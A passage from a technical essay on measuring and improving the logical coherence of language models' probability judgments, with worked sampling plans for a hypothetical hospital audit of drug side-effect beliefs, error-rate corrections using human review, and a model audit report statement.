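The researchers also checked the probabilities against each other. The overall probability that a patient has a disease should equal the average of the probabilities given each possible result of a further observation, weighted by how likely each result is. The language models usually missed this by much more than a simple statistical model trained on the real data did. The language models whose decisions best fitted their probabilities did not consistently do better on this check. Coherence therefore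 seems to be separate from the use of beliefs in decisions, and an audit of one can't replace an audit of the other.

### Larger models and more reasoning

There is some evidence that coherence improves with scale. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), Imran and colleagues introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which measures how closely a model's changes in probability follow Bayes' theorem when it sees new evidence. Among models trained only to predict text, larger and more capable ones scored higher.

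Other results don't show steady improvement as models grow. Dies and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's parameter count and the stability of its beliefs. Dragonevskiy tested models with between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters by betting against them across different question formats and negations. The largest guaranteed profits, 0.15 per unit staked, were against the 7-billion-parameter model, on facts it was unsure of.

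All the frontier models in the stock audit, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a higher average sure loss than GPT-OSS-120B, an older model. This doesn't show that they are less coherent in general. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B for their detailed experiments because it had looked unusually coherent in early tests on other data. They used each provider's default reasoning setting and did not check whether the ranking holds with other prompts.

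Reasoning can make a model's probabilities much more accurate. Filbry and colleagues gave models the complete statistical description of some invented proteins and asked them to identify one from a measurement. In one case, the correct probability for the leading candidate was 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it.

On a harder version, where no simple formula gives the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly decided that it needed a computer simulation, but it couldn't run one and made up the results. It gave one protein a probability of 0.847, when the correct figure was 0.261. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and answered 0.266. These tests give the models all the information they need to calculate the answer, so they don't show that the same models would give coherent answers to ordinary questions in separate chats.

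### Making models more coherent

A consistency check can be used to correct the answers that fail it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that does this for GPT-4o-mini. For each question, the forecaster also asks the model a related one, such as the negation. It then finds the coherent probabilities that a bettor would use to make the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the corrected answer.

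A correction does not guarantee that the new answers agree. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three rewordings of a question, and the forecaster corrects each answer using the next rewording. The first becomes about 0.55 and the second about 0.65, so they still differ by 0.1. Repeating the procedure can bring them closer, but each repetition doubles the number of questions, so four rounds take 16 forecasts for a single answer.

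The corrections made the forecaster more consistent on the rules used to correct it, and more rounds helped further. The corrections did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. An audit that used only the rules used for correction would have made the forecaster look better than it was. In the extreme case, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes every negation and rewording check, but its forecasts are useless.

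Dragonevskiy had more success by changing the model itself. During training, an opponent bet against the model's probabilities, and the model received a penalty equal to the opponent's guaranteed profit. This reduced the profit from negation bets about a hundredfold. In every run, the improvement carried over to a more complex pattern absent from training. But in half the runs, the model ended up giving uninformative answers.

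Adding a penalty for poorly calibrated probabilities solved that problem without reducing accuracy. In a later comparison, this penalty alone cut the profit from negation bets by a factor of about 2.4. The betting opponent produced the improvement across question formats. The method also worked on a second model family and on a phrasing of negation not used in training, although some sensitivity to wording remained.

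These results may not conflict with the failure of the corrected forecaster, because the two methods are very different. The forecaster's correction adjusts each answer after the model has produced it, while the method here changes how the model produces answers. The correction was also tested on forecasts, and this method on facts and small models.

The gains were only partial for the 7-billion-parameter model, and its measured incoherence was lowest when it was almost fully confident in its answers to most questions. Such answers can pass many checks without being well founded.

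## Designing and reporting a belief audit

An auditor has to define the collection of statements before finding out how many of a model's answers would have to change to make them coherent. Suppose a hospital wants to audit a model's beliefs about side effects and can collect 20,000 answers. It combines 500 drugs, 100 side effects and 20 percentages into a million statements of the form "at least 5% of patients who take this drug get stomach bleeding".

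Twenty of the side effects are broad, such as bleeding, and each has four narrower kinds, such as stomach bleeding. For the same drug and side effect, a statement with a higher percentage implies one with a lower percentage, so the statements form 50,000 ladders of 20. A statement about a narrower effect also implies the same statement about the broader one. These two rules give 1.75 million direct arrows. The closure has 17.9 million arrows because it also includes implications that follow from combining direct arrows, such as from "at least 10% get stomach bleeding" to "at least 5% get bleeding".

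A doctor can verify all of these implications by reading 80 claims such as "stomach bleeding is a kind of bleeding", since the rest can be calculated from them. The 80 claims deserve careful reading, because each wrong one adds 105,000 false implications, or 0.6% of the closure. Andrews also recommends building the questions so that their logical relations are known from the start.

### Decisions to make before the first answer

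The auditor has to decide how much weight to give each statement. Suppose doctors ask mostly about ten of the 500 drugs. If all statements count equally, about 200 of 10,000 random pairs will involve those drugs, and finding no failures among them rules out only failure rates above 1.5%. If the auditor draws 3,000 pairs from the ten drugs and 7,000 from the rest, finding no failures rules out rates above 0.12% and 0.05% respectively, with 95% confidence that both limits hold. The hospital in this example weights all statements equally to keep the arithmetic simple.

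An audit also needs a fixed wording for its questions and a fixed method of reading the answers. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two models whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, the sum was off by 0.293 on average when the researchers used the probability that the model's first word was "yes", and by 0.122 when the model wrote out its probabilities. For Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum was off by 0.064 on average.

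The ranking also depended on the measure. Jev had a better average than Qwen's written probabilities, but it missed by more than 0.1 in 19% of pairs, compared with 12% for Qwen. An auditor who chooses the measure after seeing such results can therefore decide which one ranks higher.

An audit needs to repeat some questions to separate incoherence from noise, but repeating all of them uses up the budget. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and found that its violations were about five times as large as random variation would produce. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models 1,590 prompts each and asked only a subset in three wordings, which is enough to estimate how much of the incoherence comes from rewording. Andrews adds that auditors should give a model the same role throughout, such as "you are a forecaster", because answers given in different roles need not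 agree.

Finally, the auditor writes down the sampling rule, the claim to be tested and the stopping rule, and keeps the random draws secret until the model has answered. The hospital's audit will use all 20,000 answers, whatever the results, and report exact binomial limits at 95% confidence. Andrews suggests that a second model could propose new problems based on earlier results. This is a good way to find contradictions, but the auditor must keep those checks out of the random sample.

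### Three ways to spend 20,000 answers

The first plan draws 10,000 pairs independently from the closure. If they all pass, the failure rate is below 0.03%. The closure has 17.9 pairs per statement, so a table that is ε-far from coherent has a failure rate of at least ε/17.9. Passing every check therefore rules out a distance of 0.54% or more.

In the second plan, the auditor asks the model about 20,000 randomly chosen statements and compares every related pair among them, as in the √N tester. Both members of a given pair are in the sample with probability 0.04%. If the table is ε-far, the sample contains, on average, 400ε of the separate violated pairs guaranteed by the theorem of Fischer and colleagues, and the probability that it contains none of them is about e^(−400ε). A clean result excludes a distance of 0.75%.

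Checking separate pairs, as in the first plan, does slightly better here because the closure is sparse. The second plan's 20,000 statements contain only about 7,200 related pairs, fewer than the 10,000 in the first plan. The first plan gives the lower limit as long as the closure has fewer than 25 pairs per statement, and here it has 17.9. With 100 pairs per statement, the limit would be 3% for the first plan and still 0.75% for the second. Repetition also favors the first plan, because asking everything three times triples its limit but multiplies the second plan's by nine, to almost 7%.

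The third plan picks 1,000 of the 50,000 ladders at random and asks about all 20 statements in each. If all 1,000 are coherent, fewer than 0.3% of the 50,000 ladders contain a contradiction. Repairing a ladder takes at most ten changed answers, so changing fewer than 0.15% of all answers would make all 50,000 ladders coherent.

That limit is much lower than the other two, but it covers only contradictions within a ladder. If the model accepts every statement about narrower side effects and rejects every statement about broader ones, each ladder is perfectly coherent, yet 20% of all answers have to change.

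The best plan depends on where the contradictions are. The table gives the chance of finding at least one in three cases, and adds a fourth plan that spends half the budget on 5,000 pairs and half on 500 ladders:

| The model's contradictions | Answers that must change | 10,000 pairs | 20,000 statements | 1,000 ladders | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violated pair in each of 500 ladders | 0.05% | 24% | 18% | over 99.9% | 99% |
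| Accepts all narrower effects, rejects all broader ones | 20% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0% | over 99.9% |
| For one drug, accepts the ten highest percentages and rejects the ten lowest | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 99% | 86% | over 99% |

I would choose the fourth plan, since the hospital doesn't know which case it faces. The plan's disadvantage is a weaker limit on the distance. If its 5,000 pairs show no violations, the auditor can rule out only distances above 1.3%, rather than above 0.54%, partly because they must divide the permitted error between two tests.

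If the answers are probabilities, the limits on the distance for the first two plans double to about 1.1% and 1.5%, because the theorem then guarantees only half as many separate violated pairs. The limit for the ladders rises to 0.28%.

Checking groups as a whole is also the only way to catch some errors in probabilities. Li and colleagues asked Jev ten linked questions about each text, where exactly one of three labels had to apply. Jev gave the three labels an average probability of 0.38. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, since they add up to 0.76, but all three add up to 1.14 when they should add up to 1.

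### The cost of finding the implications

A model's answers can be very cheap. Li and colleagues paid 7.6 cents for 3,360 answers from Jev, and at that price 20,000 would cost 45 cents. Large reasoning models cost far more, but finding and verifying the implications may still be the most expensive part of an audit.

The hospital avoids most of that work by using a template. Suppose it instead had a million ordinary sentences with the same number of implications among them. Only one pair in 28,000 would be an implication, so drawing sentences at random could not supply the 10,000 pairs that the first plan needs. Someone would have to write a consequence for each sampled sentence. The failure rate would then apply to the pairs that this writer tends to produce, so the limit on the distance would no longer follow.

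The second plan has 400 million ordered pairs of sentences, so a program that wrongly marks one in 100,000 as an implication would add about 4,000 false implications to the 7,200 real ones. The third plan has only 380,000 ordered pairs, half of them real implications, so the same error rate would add about two false ones. Closely related sentences are harder to judge, so the third plan would probably add more than two, but still far fewer than the second.

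### When a supposed implication is false

The Leap-of-Thought data set contains 1,289 triples such as "a bird has a wing", "a blackbird is a bird" and "a blackbird has a wing". Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) used it to test several language models in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* and discarded 593 of the triples (46%) as flawed. Some included statements with the wrong truth label, such as "a flower is a plant", which the data set lists as never true. Others included statements that are neither always true nor always false, such as "a plant is not a tall plant".

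A consistency check doesn't use truth labels, so wrong labels don't affect it, and 46% is not an estimate of how many implications were false. But loose generalisations can cause errors. Most people would accept "a bird can fly" and "a penguin is a bird" but reject "a penguin can fly". If a model gave the same answers, the check would count them as a contradiction, even though they fit what people normally mean by the first sentence.

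Ward and colleagues also scored a triple only if the model accepted its first two statements. This prevents a model from failing because it rejects the link between the statements, but each model is then scored on a different set of triples. GPT-4 accepted the conclusion in 84.7% of its scored triples.

In the hospital's collection, three or four wrong claims among the 80 would make about 2% of the supposed implications false. Suppose the model is perfectly coherent, but every false implication looks violated. About 200 of 10,000 random pairs then fail, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.25%. More pairs would only bring the limit closer to 2%. From the answers alone, the auditor can't distinguish this model from one that really contradicts itself on 2% of pairs. Even if only half of the false implications look violated, the limit is about 1.2%. (The false implications that pass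 are nearly harmless. They just make the sample of real implications a little smaller.)

Human review solves this problem. The auditor shuffles the 200 apparent failures with 200 randomly chosen pairs that passed, and gives all 400 to reviewers who can't see the model's answers. Suppose the reviewers reject all 200 failures as false implications and confirm that all 200 passes are real ones. By the rule of three, at least 98.5% of the 9,800 passed pairs are real implications, and the upper limit on the failure rate falls from 2.25% to about 0.03%.

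### Correcting the rate from a reviewed subsample

If there are too many failures to review, the auditor can review a subsample and correct the rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. In terms of consistency checks, it is:

true rate = (apparent rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

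The false alarm rate is the share of consistent pairs that look violated. The detection rate is the share of real contradictions that look violated, which is 100% if the answers are a plain "true" or "false". If 3% of pairs look violated, the false alarm rate is 2% and the detection rate is 100%, the true contradiction rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), or 1.02%.

Lee and colleagues' confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in the auditor's estimate of the false alarm rate. Suppose the 3% comes from 10,000 pairs, and reviewers find that 10 of 500 pairs without a real contradiction look violated. The interval then runs from 0% to 2.2%, and almost all of its width comes from the small number of reviews.

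Reviewing the 300 apparent failures would be much more informative and require 200 fewer reviews. If 102 of them were real, the interval would be 0.83% to 1.24%. When contradictions are rare, it makes sense to review the apparent failures and use the formula only if there are too many to review.

The formula is more useful when another language model reads two long answers and decides whether they conflict, because that model will also miss some contradictions. With a detection rate of 90%, the corrected rate in the example rises to 1.14%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten reviews each of pairs with and without a contradiction, then concentrating on the type that adds more uncertainty. Here, almost all the uncertainty comes from the pairs without a contradiction.

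An auditor who compares two models should estimate the error rates separately for each. If the false alarm rate is 2% for one model's answers and 3% for the other's, two equally coherent models will appear to differ by about one percentage point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a modest remaining bias can reverse the order of two nearly tied models.

### Checks that language models write

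Auditors often have a language model write the implications and then verify them. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. They read 100 of the implications and contradictions the model wrote and judged 74 valid. The model then verified them itself and kept 33, of which 27 were valid. Verification raised the valid share from 74% to 82%, but it also discarded 47 of the 74 valid statements.

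On a second data set, only about a third of the supposed implications followed strictly, although most of the rest were plausible. The instructions may have encouraged the looser ones, because one of their examples of a logical implication was that if Stephen Hawking was born and raised in Russia, he has a Russian passport. A model could accept that premise and doubt that he has the passport without making a logical mistake.

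Today's models are probably much better at verifying test items, but it matters what they are asked to check. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5-Pro to check items that other models had written, and found no malformed ones in the sample. That check covered format and structure, and deliberately left out whether the content was correct.

A verifier can also make the model under test look more coherent than it is. If the two models are similar, the verifier may fail to recognise the same implications that the other model violates, and discard them as invalid. Suppose 10% of the real implications are hard, and the model violates 5% of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Its failure rate is 0.5%. If the verifier discards 80% of the hard implications and keeps all the easy ones, the measured rate will be about 0.11%. Reviewing the remaining pairs would not reveal the error,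 because they are all valid. Reviewers also need to read a sample of the discarded pairs, and it helps if the verifier comes from a different developer.

Losing the hard checks matters more as models improve. Potash found that current models nearly always passed simple checks, such as whether probabilities add up to 1, but did less well when the probability of an event had to match the weighted average of its probabilities under several possible explanations. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent of the seven models, was off by an average of 0.08 in log-odds, which is about the difference between 50% and 52%.

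Selecting checks by relevance similarly changes what the failure rate means. When a check combined several forecasting questions, Paleka and colleagues had a language model score 2,000 possible combinations and kept the 200 most relevant. This removed absurd questions, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%, but the failure rates describe only the most relevant tenth of the combinations.

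### A model report statement

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that evaluators say whether they have corrected a rate, how they estimated the error rates, and which sources of randomness the interval covers. If the hospital used the half-and-half plan and found a few contradictions, its auditors could report the following:

> We audited one version of the model on 1,000,000 statements of the form "at least 5% of patients who take this drug get stomach bleeding", covering 500 drugs, 100 side effects and 20 percentages, and weighted them equally. We asked about each statement in a new conversation, in one English wording, and counted it as believed if the probability of "yes" was above one half. We tested two types of rule: a higher percentage implies a lower one, and a narrower side effect implies the broader one. Applied repeatedly, these rules link 17.9 million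 pairs of statements. We drew 5,000 of these pairs at random and, separately, 500 of the 50,000 ladders, each of which contains the 20 statements about one drug and one side effect. We fixed both sample sizes in advance, used every planned answer, and published the random seed after the model had answered. The model refused no questions. Nine of the 5,000 pairs looked violated, but reviewers who could not see the answers traced two of these to a faulty rule that treated fainting as a kind of dizziness. We removed that rule and all 29 sampled pairs that depended on it, including those that had passed. Of the remaining 4,971 pairs, 7 were violated (0.14%, interval 0.05% to 0.31%). Of the 500 ladders, 11 contained a contradiction (2.2%, interval 1.0% to 4.2%). The two intervals have joint 95% confidence. They account for the random choice of pairs and ladders, but not for reviewers' mistakes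 or variation between repeated answers. We conclude that making all the answers coherent would require changing between 0.05% and 5.6% of them. We do not claim that the answers are true, or that the model is equally coherent about the drugs doctors ask about most. We did not test other wordings, longer conversations, stated probabilities, or rules that link three or more statements, and the results do not apply to later versions of the model.
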